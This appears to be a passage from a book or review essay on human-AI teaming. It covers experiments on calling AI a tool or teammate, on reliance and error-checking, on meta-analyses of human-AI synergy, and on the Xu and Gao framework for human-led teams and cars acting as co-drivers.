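Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, tried to make some readers see an AI system as a tool and others see it as a teammate, but both groups thought it was a tool. About 150 of the 217 participants read about a working day with an AI system, which the text presented as either a tool or a teammate. The others read about a human assistant. The "teammate" version called the system a teammate and also had it show initiative. Yet on a slider from 1 for "tool" to 100 for "teammate",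 readers of that version rated the system 31 on average, and readers of the "tool" version rated it 28.

The researchers then ignored the label and compared people by the role they perceived the AI as having. Seeing the AI as a teammate correlated with team cohesion at 0.80, which is unusually high for a psychological questionnaire, probably because the two scales measured almost the same thing. One item for the teammate role was "The AI and I together form a social unit", and one for cohesion was "I have a good relationship with the AI". Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the two may be the same construct. If so, their conclusion that firms benefit when staff see AI as a teammate is nearly circular.

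Announcements may fail because people already have opinions about AI, and a paragraph of text is weak evidence against them. A system's behavior seems more persuasive. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people found an AI system more teammate-like when it gave cues about its actions inside the shared work environment than when it worked on a separate screen.

In the desert-survival experiment of 1996, the team name had no effect either. In groups of people, badges and a team name on the door had been enough to make members more open to one another's messages. Nass and colleagues suspected that a shared name works only if it makes people feel they depend on one another. If so, the accounting firm's email about Max would matter less than the rule that the programmer can't release her code until Max has reviewed it.

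*The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) found that people's reactions to an AI depend on how much responsibility it has as well as what it is called. In the first experiment, calling the system a tool slightly improved people's sense of job security and their willingness to adopt it. People accepted an AI teammate that shared a task equally with them, but they generally felt less secure in their jobs the more responsibility it had. The second experiment found that endorsements from coworkers, or good past experience with the system, could offset this. In both experiments, participants judged a teammate they had not yet worked with.

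In *Cracking the Case Together* (Breckner, Schönböck and colleagues, 2026), people solved a mystery in conversation with a real system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an Anthropic model now several generations old. Some came to see it as a tool and others as a teammate or colleague. Those who saw it as a teammate felt more cohesion, and their conversations were more collaborative and showed more positive emotion, but they did not necessarily perform better or worse. As in the employee survey, it is unclear which came first, since an enjoyable conversation could itself make the model seem like a colleague. The performance result still counts against the hope that people will do better work once they think of AI as a teammate.

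Even the role a user perceives an AI system to have may be inconsistent. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) uses "relational dissonance" for a mismatch between the position people say they give an AI system and how they interact with it. The programmer might insist that Max is only software and still feel awkward about rejecting its third fix in a row.

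### Trusting a system and checking its work

Most of these studies measured attitudes. Researchers usually treat trust as an attitude that people report and reliance as something they do, such as adopting a system's advice or changing its output. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) applies this distinction to AI agents. A vignette, a short written scenario, is a good way to isolate a word's effect on attitudes because everything else in the text can stay the same. But people reading a vignette have no work from the AI to check, so the method can't show whether the word "teammate" makes anyone miss a mistake.

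Users' attitudes to an AI also don't reliably predict their behaviour. In the puzzle experiment with the recorded "Puzzle Master", Riedl and colleagues found that teams trusted the voice less when its hints were useless, but it still steered what they paid attention to. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the way models were presented changed the mental capacities people attributed to them, but had "nuanced" effects on how much people relied on the models' answers. So people don't simply rely more on a system that seems to have more of a mind.

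*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common ways to measure reliance. One counts how often people switch from their own answer to the AI's, and the other calculates how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. Switching to a correct answer is sensible, so a study has to look separately at what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong. Someone who rejected every answer would catch every error but get no benefit from the system.

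*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teaming, found that knowing the AI's role, who had control and who was responsible makes a study's evidence easier to interpret than the label "teammate" alone does. For example, a study in which an AI system advises one person privately can support claims about that person's trust and decisions, but it provides little evidence about how a whole team coordinates.

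### Testing the worry about control

Critics of teaming fear that people who work beside an AI teammate check less and step in too late. To test whether the word "teammate" contributes to this, an experimenter would give everyone the same system, with the same permissions and output, and randomly vary only whether it was called a teammate. People would use the system long enough to get used to it being right. The experimenter would then plant faults and record how many of the faults people caught, how many false alarms they raised, and whether they stopped the system before it did damage.

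At the accounting firm, half the programmers might work with "Max, your teammate" and half with "the fix generator". Both groups would get the same twenty fixes a night, and every two weeks one fix would put the wrong tax on a test invoice. To compare the effect of the name with the effect of autonomy, a second random split could give some programmers an agent that needs approval for every change and others an agent that doesn't.

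Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, ran much of this experiment. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 813 of whom later completed a review task and passed an attention check. Each manager had twenty minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. All three groups received the same documents, but one group read that its members had produced the drafts with an AI tool, another that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex.

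Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers then looked separately at managers who said their organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, who made up 23 per cent of those surveyed. The table shows how the results changed when the AI was called an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool", with the tool group's average in brackets. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors.

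| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | −0.004 (0.48) | +0.015 (0.49) | −0.069 (0.44) |
| Requested a second review, at a possible cost | +3 points (46%) | −3 points (45%) | +22 points (50%) |
| Responsibility taken by the manager, out of 100 | −2 (59) | +1 (62) | −9 (51) |
| Responsibility given to the AI system, out of 100 | +3 (14) | +2 (12) | +8 (19) |

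In the last column, accuracy fell by about 16 per cent. It did not fall when managers in those organisations thought a human employee had written the drafts, so the word "employee" alone can't explain the drop. Wiles and colleagues think the label changes behaviour only where the organisation has made it credible. This would also fit the failed vignettes, whose readers had no reason to take an AI teammate seriously.

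The finding for organisations without AI agents on the chart is the more certain of the two. The margin of error makes a fall in accuracy of more than about 0.02 unlikely, so the name alone did little or no harm to checking there. The gap between the two kinds of organisation is much less certain, with an estimate of 0.084 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16. If the survey's figure of 23 per cent also applied to those who finished the task, only about sixty managers with AI agents on the chart saw each version. The evidence for shifts in responsibility is weaker, because the difference between the two kinds of organisation was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

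The researchers also had no control over which organisations had AI agents on their charts. Those organisations were larger, and more of them were in technology and finance. The pattern did not reappear when the researchers divided managers by AI use, industry or company size instead, but the managers could have differed in some other way.

The scenarios also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool and had made the drafts with it themselves. Those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had reported to them for six months and had written the drafts for them. Managers might check a new tool's work more carefully than the work of a system they had used for six months, whatever it was called. They were not as lenient with the human Alex, who had also been there for six months. That counts against this explanation, but people may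 judge a machine's track record differently from a new colleague's.

Several accounts of the experiment left out that its main result came from a subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by three of the researchers and a colleague, states that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was an "employee". O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) gives the same figure as if it applied to everyone in the study. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* does mention the subgroup and makes clear that the overall differences were insignificant.

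O'Donnell also treats the extra requests for review as a waste of time, but the draft paper's figures suggest they were not. The task paid managers for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. Among managers with AI agents on the chart, those who read "AI employee" made the right choice more often than those who read "AI tool". They checked less well but were more likely to ask for help when they needed it. Their requests make more work for whoever does the second review, but they are also a safeguard if someone is available to do it.

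Even the managers in the tool group caught only about 41 per cent of the errors, so the label was not their biggest problem. A firm that wants its programmer to find wrong tax calculations would probably gain more by giving her fewer fixes to read than by changing what it calls Max.

The experiment tested how managers review finished work, which is only half of the worry about control. The managers had no running system to interrupt, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice an agent editing the wrong files and stop it in time. They also spent twenty minutes with ALEX-3, which existed only as a description. A large company that is introducing agents one department at a time could fill much of this gap by randomly choosing which departments list the agents on the org chart, planting the same faults in every department, and timing how long people take to step in.

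## Whether humans and AI together do better than either alone

The accounting firm might accept that its programmer misses some of the agent's mistakes if the two together still do better work than either would alone. Advocates often justify teaming this way. Suppose the programmer alone correctly fixes 70 of 100 faults, and the agent alone fixes 90. If together they fix 85, the programmer does better with the agent than without it, but the firm would have had five more faults fixed if the agent had worked alone.

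Researchers call it "human augmentation" when a person does better with AI than without it. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the pair must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In this example, the pair would have to fix more than 90 faults. Augmentation may be enough for a hospital if the law requires a doctor to make the decision. But a firm that is free to choose, and cares only about performance, needs synergy to justify the team, since it could otherwise give the work to whichever does it better. To test for synergy, researchers have to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, but many well-known studies leave out the AI alone.

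### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) statistically summarizes 106 experiments that tested humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes. Each effect size expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, so researchers can compare results from different tasks, such as sorting images and predicting house prices.

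People working with AI outperformed people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. However, they did worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone, with an effect size of 0.23. The table shows how this comparison varied with the task and with whether the human or the AI was better at it.

| Experiments | Joint performance minus the better of the two alone | 95 per cent confidence interval |
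|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks leave more room for sharing the work. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the routine detail. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

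Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered even more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people advice from an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

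The comparison is slightly unfair to human-AI teams. When the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment has probably been a little lucky, and the team has to beat that score. This luck is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as 0.54. A firm also can't always tell in advance whether its staff or its software will do better.

The result mainly concerns earlier systems, most of which did not generate text or images. In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis provides much more evidence about taking advice than about sharing work as the programmer and the agent do. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, also notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

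### Generative AI has not closed the gap

Vaccaro and colleagues hoped in 2024 that generative AI would make synergy more common. To keep up with new research, they built a system of AI agents that finds experiments, reads them, extracts the figures and updates the meta-analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results as of 26 October 2026. These results cover only generative AI, and almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis.

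Generative AI usually helps the person using it, but on average the two together do worse than the better of them would alone. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of those effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

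The synergy results vary widely, and the researchers estimate that about 94 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Synergy tended to be higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. The new result is stronger, but it still compares different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

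The automated method could also have introduced mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI model from a different family check more, but they acknowledge that different models may make similar errors. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review takes time, so many of the systems tested are older than those firms now use.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found a more encouraging result on a different kind of task. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two AI models. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People also improved when working with Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39 per cent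 right alone. They even improved on questions the AI could not answer alone, so the improvement can't have come only from copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as the gain from working together that neither partner's contribution explains alone. The GPT-4o result also counts as synergy on the usual definition, because the pairs did better than both the people alone and the model alone. People who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from working with it, although they were no better at answering questions alone. A firm's strongest programmer may therefore not be the best person to work with an agent.

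The researchers then applied the same analysis to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received an AI system's answer and explanation but could not talk to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who answered alone. This suggests that being able to question an AI helps people catch its mistakes. But the two datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only reason for the different results.

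GPT-4o is also an old model, and it left a human partner plenty of room to improve on its answers. If a newer model answered 99 per cent of these questions correctly, even a perfect human partner could raise the score by only one percentage point.

### Learning when the AI is wrong

Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers run experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Those conditions make it hard to learn when to trust an AI system.

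Only ten of the papers included experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those experiments, the combination outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12, while in the rest it fell short by 0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers: the combination fell short by 0.31 without feedback and was 0.30 ahead with it. An explanation may sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback helps people learn which explanations to believe.

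The advantage for feedback with explanations rests on 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments randomly varied whether people received feedback. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that do. If their explanation is right, the accounting firm still has reason to worry. The programmer has months to learn the agent's habits, but she may not hear about a wrong tax calculation until a customer complains weeks later, and she may never find out that a fix she rejected was good.

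### Two field experiments without the AI alone

People often cite workplace experiments as evidence that AI makes a good teammate. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best known, run at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, employees developed product ideas for their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. The published analysis covers 791 professionals, whereas the 2025 working paper of the same title reported 776.

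Experts rated the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced. The table shows the average improvement, in standard deviations, over one person working without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (baseline) | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, which is why Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare AI to a teammate. This is good evidence that AI helps people working alone. The evidence that it helps an existing team is weaker, because the difference between two people with AI and two people without it was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Adding a human colleague barely changed the average quality of work by someone who already had AI.

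The experiment can't show synergy, because GPT-4 never wrote proposals by itself. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of GPT-4's sentences in their final version. GPT-4 might have done nearly as well without the participants, or they might have shaped its output by using their knowledge of the business in their instructions.

A human colleague may have helped more with outstanding ideas. About 15 per cent of the proposals by two people with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8 per cent of those by one person with AI. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061), so it should be tested again before a company reorganises because of it.

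The AI did not help people to choose between ideas. Each person or team came up with five ideas and selected one to develop. Two-person teams without AI selected their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for participants with AI. The final proposals of those with AI were still better, because they were choosing from better ideas. Poorer selection matters more for the programmer, whose main job is now to judge the agent's work, than it did at Procter & Gamble.

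In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested an AI agent that was closer to a teammate. They randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make online advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent ran on GPT-4o and shared a workspace with its partner, where it could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an advertisement. Each team had 40 minutes, and the teams produced 11,024 advertisements in total.

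People working with the agent produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than people working in pairs, but the pairs still made more in total. Human raters preferred the text from human-AI teams and the images from human-human teams, and the text from human-AI teams was less varied. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where users saw them about 4.9 million times. There was no significant overall difference between the two kinds of team in how often people clicked, what each click cost, or how long people spent reading the report.

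This experiment had no condition in which either a person or the agent worked alone, so it can't measure augmentation or synergy. It is more useful for deciding whether an agent could replace a second person. For this task, the agent could save labour without making the advertisements noticeably more or less effective.

Ju and Aral also found that friendly and social messages were associated with higher output in human-human teams. In human-AI teams, people who sent more of these messages produced fewer and worse advertisements, while those who stuck to the task did better. The researchers did not control how people wrote, so the messages may not have caused the difference. Still, the finding offers little support for the idea that people get better work out of an agent by treating it like a human colleague.

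### A good pilot and a poor teammate

The usual test for synergy doesn't work for every team. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI system can't do alone, which include much of the work that people form teams to do. For these tasks, researchers can compare a human-AI team with a team of people.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) did this for the remotely piloted aircraft whose crews had begun to copy their software teammate's way of communicating. Each crew had a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who used text chat to coordinate photographing a series of targets. For each photograph, the navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer told the others whether the picture was good (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016, *Synthetic Teammates as Team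 Players*). If anyone left out a message or sent it late, the whole crew had to wait.

Ten crews had a software pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had an experienced pilot from the research staff. Crews with the software did as well on the overall mission as those with an inexperienced pilot but processed targets less efficiently. Crews with the experienced pilot outperformed both.

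The software was a competent pilot. It had scored 889 in test runs with simple software partners, while the human pilots in the experiment averaged 767. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the human pilots had to work with human partners. Still, the results fit Cooke and colleagues' prediction that the software would do better independently than as a team player.

The software could understand and answer misspelt messages, but it was poor at anticipating what the others would need, so they had to keep asking it for information. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions* explains that effective crews in this simulator send more information unprompted than they request, which shows that they can anticipate one another's needs. According to *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, crews with software members also respond less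 well to unexpected events, partly for the same reason.

This software followed about 2,400 hand-built rules, so its failings don't carry over directly to current agents. But the experiment shows why a firm can't predict a team's performance by adding up its members' abilities. The accounting firm's agent might write excellent code but fail to mention that a fix will change the invoices the programmer is due to send that morning.

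### When to accept advice

For a similar reason, the most accurate AI system is not always the best partner. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, show this with a simple mathematical model. A person receives advice from an AI system, along with the chance that it is right. She can accept the advice or ignore it and solve the problem herself. She gains 1 point for a right answer and loses *b* points for a wrong one. If she solves the problem herself, she also loses *c* points for the time and effort it takes.

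| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 1 | −*b* |
| Solve it herself | 1 − *c* | −*b* − *c* |

Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, and *a* the chance that she is right if she solves the problem herself. On average, accepting earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*b*, and solving earns *a* − (1 − *a*)*b* − *c*. Accepting is better when

*p* > *a* − *c*/(1 + *b*).

Suppose she is always right when she does the work (*a* = 1), a mistake loses as much as a right answer earns (*b* = 1), and solving a problem uses up half that amount (*c* = 0.5). The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, so she should accept any advice that is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

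One AI system is 74 per cent reliable in every case. This is just below the threshold, so she ignores it, solves every case herself and earns 0.5 per case. A second system is 95 per cent reliable in half of the cases and 50 per cent reliable in the rest, and it flags the reliable cases. She accepts its advice in those, earning 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 per case, and solves the others herself for 0.5. She averages 0.7 per case with the second system, although it is less reliable overall, at 72.5 per cent.

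The better partner, the uneven system, saves her effort but lowers her accuracy. She does half the work and gets 97.5 per cent of the answers right, whereas with the steady system she does all the work and gets everything right. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious a mistake is. If the penalty for a wrong answer were nine times the reward for a right one, the threshold would rise to 0.95, and the uneven system would be worth no more to her than the steady one.

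Under the model's assumptions, the person knows exactly how reliable each piece of advice is and always acts on it sensibly. Neither was true of the radiologists who overrode an AI system when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. The person is also assumed to be equally good at every case and unable to check advice faster than they could solve the whole problem.

Bansal and colleagues then trained AI systems to maximise the team's payoff instead of the systems' own accuracy. They tested them with simulated users who followed the rule, using four real datasets on subjects such as lending and hospital deaths. The expected payoff, calculated from the system's confidence in the right answer, mostly went up. But when they counted the actual right and wrong answers, the payoff went down on all four datasets. They proved with the model that the most accurate system need not be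 the best partner, but they had not yet found a dependable way to train a better one.

### The cost of overruling the AI

In that example, the person never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but real people do. Surprisingly few such mistakes are enough to cancel out the benefit of involving a person.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the programmer corrects half of its ten errors, bringing the total to 95 correct answers. If she also wrongly overrules five of the agent's 90 correct answers, or about 5.6 per cent, the total falls back to 90 and she has added nothing. If she wrongly overrules 10 per cent of them, she loses nine and ends up with 86, which is worse than if she had accepted everything.

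More generally, let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *r* the share of its errors that the person repairs, and *f* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. Together they get *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*r* of the cases right. This is better than the AI alone only if

*f* < *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The table applies this to AI systems of different accuracy, with a person who always repairs half of the errors.

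| Right answers from the AI, per 1,000 | Errors the person repairs | Share of right answers she can wrongly overrule before the result gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 21.4% |
| 900 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 990 | 5 | 0.5% |

As the AI improves, people have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Someone who improved the results of last year's agent could worsen those of this year's, even if her judgement hasn't changed. This may be partly why combinations did so badly in the meta-analysis when the AI alone was better than the human alone. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, for example, the joint score was four points below the AI's, so for every 100 reviews, people spoiled four more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

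The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If the programmer rejects a good fix, the customer may wait another day for it. If she approves a bad one, the firm may send out hundreds of wrong bills. If a bad fix did as much damage as ten needless delays, her five repairs would offset 50 needless rejections, and she could reject more than half of the agent's good fixes before the firm was worse off. She would look like a failure as a partner in an experiment that counts only right and wrong answers, even though she was doing what the firm needed.

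### Why more intervention can mean worse results

In a hypothetical example, two programmers each review the same 100 fixes from an AI agent, 90 of which are good. For simplicity, all mistakes are equally serious, and overruling a good fix always produces a bad one. One programmer steps in seven times, repairing five bad fixes and spoiling two good ones, and ends up with 93 good fixes. The other steps in 20 times, repairing seven and spoiling 13, and ends up with 84. The second programmer caught more of the agent's errors, but her review left the firm with six fewer good fixes than the agent produced alone.

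Stepping in improves the expected result only when the person is more likely than the AI to be right about that case. If she starts with the cases where her advantage is greatest, each further intervention helps less, and eventually further interventions do harm. The team therefore usually performs best when she intervenes less often than she could. With the uneven AI system described earlier, for example, the person earned the most by accepting its advice in half of the cases and solving the rest herself. If an AI system were better than its human partner at every kind of case, the best result would come from never intervening, and there would be no performance reason to have a team.

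This makes it risky to argue from synergy that people should stay in charge. Like Group Captain Miller's remark about improvisation, such an argument weakens as machines improve. People who base human authority on legal and moral responsibility instead may have to accept somewhat lower performance in some kinds of work.

The right to overrule an AI system doesn't lower performance by itself, however, because only the overrides people make can make its answers worse. The programmer could keep full authority over every fix and use it only where she is likely to be right. It is hard to know where that is, but the firm could find out by saving each fix as the agent first wrote it, recording what she changed, and later testing both versions. It might find that she improves fixes that depend on tax law but makes the ones about database queries worse. She could then spend her mornings on the tax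 law fixes, and she would learn which of her rejections had been mistakes.

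## Human-centred teaming with a human leader

The accounting firm could accept the agent as part of the programmer's team and still put her in charge of it. Wei Xu and Zaifeng Gao, human-factors researchers at Zhejiang University in China, have turned this arrangement into a general framework. They take the critics' worry about losing control seriously but see teaming as a way to put human-centred AI into practice, as long as a human leads the team.

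### Two agents in one system

The framework builds on a theory by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who analyse people and machines as one unit that perceives, decides and acts. They call this unit a joint cognitive system. The machine doesn't have to be clever, so a driver and an ordinary car count as one. They can crash even if the driver has good eyesight and the car has good brakes.

Xu and Gao take from this theory the idea that a team's performance depends both on how good each part is and on how well the parts work together. The software pilot, for example, flew well but left its crew asking for information. Xu and Gao add that the AI system is a cognitive agent in its own right, and that the human has ultimate authority over it. That authority doesn't follow from the theory, which explains how joint systems perform but not who should command them. In *Transitioning to human interaction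 with AI systems*, Xu had already called for a human to be the ultimate decision maker for ordinary automated machines as well as for AI.

The framework describes the thinking on each side using Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. When a ball rolls into the road, for example, a driver sees it, realises that children are probably playing nearby, and expects one of them to run after it. The AI system has three matching levels, which *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls sensing, reasoning and forecasting. On both sides, the surroundings can draw attention, as when the ball catches the driver's eye, or a goal can direct it, as when she is looking for a turning.

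An interface connects the human and the AI system. It may combine a screen, speech and sensors that monitor the driver, so information passes in both directions. The two are meant to use it to share their awareness of the situation, their task and goals, trust, decisions and control.

Xu and Gao draw three overlapping circles around the human-AI pair, for human needs, technology and ethics. They think a project fails if it neglects any of the three. A car designed without regard to ethics will eventually harm people, one without adequate technology won't work, and one that doesn't meet its driver's needs may be too awkward to use.

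So far the framework is a list of what a good team needs, with little on how to achieve it. The diagram includes "trust", for example, but doesn't explain how much trust is appropriate or what happens when it is misplaced. Xu and Gao call the framework conceptual and want researchers to validate it in different fields.

### The car as a co-driver

Xu and Gao apply the framework to cars that drive themselves part of the time. They think the usual design requires the driver to watch the car for mistakes, which nobody can keep up. They would make the car a co-driver instead.

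| | Car that the driver supervises | Car as a co-driver |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the work | A fixed level of automation determines who does what | Driver and car divide the work as conditions change |
| The driver's job | Watching the car and stepping in | Taking part in the driving and leading the team |
| Communication | The driver gives an instruction and the car responds | The car also monitors the driver and can speak first |
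| Leadership | Unclear | The driver leads and has final control in an emergency |

Suppose the car is approaching roadworks where the lane markings disappear. A supervised car might follow the markings until it loses them, then sound an alarm and leave the driver to steer. A co-driver could tell her a kilometre earlier that the markings are getting hard to read, detect that she is looking at her phone, and ask which lane she wants. This would involve her in the driving before the difficult stretch begins.

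*MILD* (2026) describes a system with a similar aim, which monitors both the driver and the road and suggests actions with explanations, so that the driver becomes an "active manager" of the car. The paper cites earlier findings that partial automation can make driving more mentally demanding, largely because drivers can't see what the car is going to do and the car has little information about the driver.

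Final control in an emergency is the weakest part of the driving example. The driver has time to decide about roadworks a kilometre away, but if a lorry drops its load thirty metres ahead on a motorway, she has about a second, and the car must brake before she can decide. Handing her the wheel then could make matters worse. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded 41 drivers in a simulator as they resumed manual control. It identifies the first seconds afterwards as a period of raised risk, when a driver's state of mind is changing rapidly.

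Xu and Gao suggest that a person could keep final control of Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves everywhere, by operating them remotely over a 5G mobile network. A remote operator could help a car that had stopped at a blocked road, but could hardly see a falling load and react within a second. People can control that kind of emergency only in advance, by deciding how the car should brake and swerve. Authority then lies with an engineer or a regulator rather than with the passenger in the car.

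Xu and Gao also state that cars up to Level 4 need a driver to take part. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, however, a Level 4 car must be able to reach safety without a driver in the conditions it is built for, so the co-driver makes most sense at lower levels. In *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, published two years later, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) named only Levels 2 and 3 as needing the driver's active participation.

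### Who leads in the later versions

The Zhejiang team has since made the human leader more prominent. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) includes human leadership in its description of the joint system, and Xu insists that any AI system inspired by teaming must retain human leadership.

Gao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account, borrowing three kinds of leadership from research on human teams. Vertical leadership means somebody at the top directs the others. Gao and colleagues give this role to humans, especially for strategic and ethical decisions. Shared leadership means members take the lead in whatever they are best at. For human-AI teams, Gao and colleagues rename it "shared responsibilities", because AI lacks the intentions and ethical judgement that leading requires, and because cultures differ in how readily they accept shared leadership. Transformational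 leadership means helping others to develop. They assign this to the AI system, which is supposed to extend what people can do.

Crediting AI with "transformative leadership" is odd if it lacks the judgement to share leadership. A good textbook also helps people develop, but that doesn't make it a leader. Sharing "responsibility" makes even less sense, since the accounting firm's agent can't be held accountable for a wrong bill. The sensible reading is that people and AI systems share the tasks while people stay accountable for all of them. Elsewhere in the paper, Gao and colleagues do leave final accountability with the human operator.

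A harder problem is their recommendation to divide work "AI first", which gives people only the tasks that AI systems can't complete. In 1960, Licklider contrasted his symbiosis with a very similar arrangement, in which people did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. As AI improves, the leader would do less of the work herself and have less recent practice to draw on when she needed to overrule the AI.

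The team has also extended the framework beyond a single human-AI pair. *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science* (Xu, Gao and Ge, 2024) describes networks of joint systems whose overall performance depends on how well they work together. Gao, Zhao and colleagues apply this idea to cars that exchange information with one another and with the road. Each driver leads only her own car, so it is unclear who would lead the network.

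### What the team has tested

Gao and colleagues state in their 2026 review that a series of studies has confirmed that their team's frameworks are effective. The studies they describe date from 2021 to 2024 and mostly concern trust and the feeling of being in control.

*Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, found that drivers' trust matched the risk outside only when a panel in the car showed them both what the car detected and what it predicted. This is useful evidence for the interface, because a driver who trusts the car less in heavy traffic is more likely to be paying attention when it makes a mistake. But the finding is about trust, and a driver who trusts the car the right amount may still be unable to stop it in time.

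A 2024 doctoral thesis identified four components of people's sense of control when they work with AI: being able to act on their own decisions, being able to influence events and their partner, having strategies for gaining control directly, and having strategies for coping without it. The last component is a reason for caution about the measure, because someone who copes well may feel in control when she isn't.

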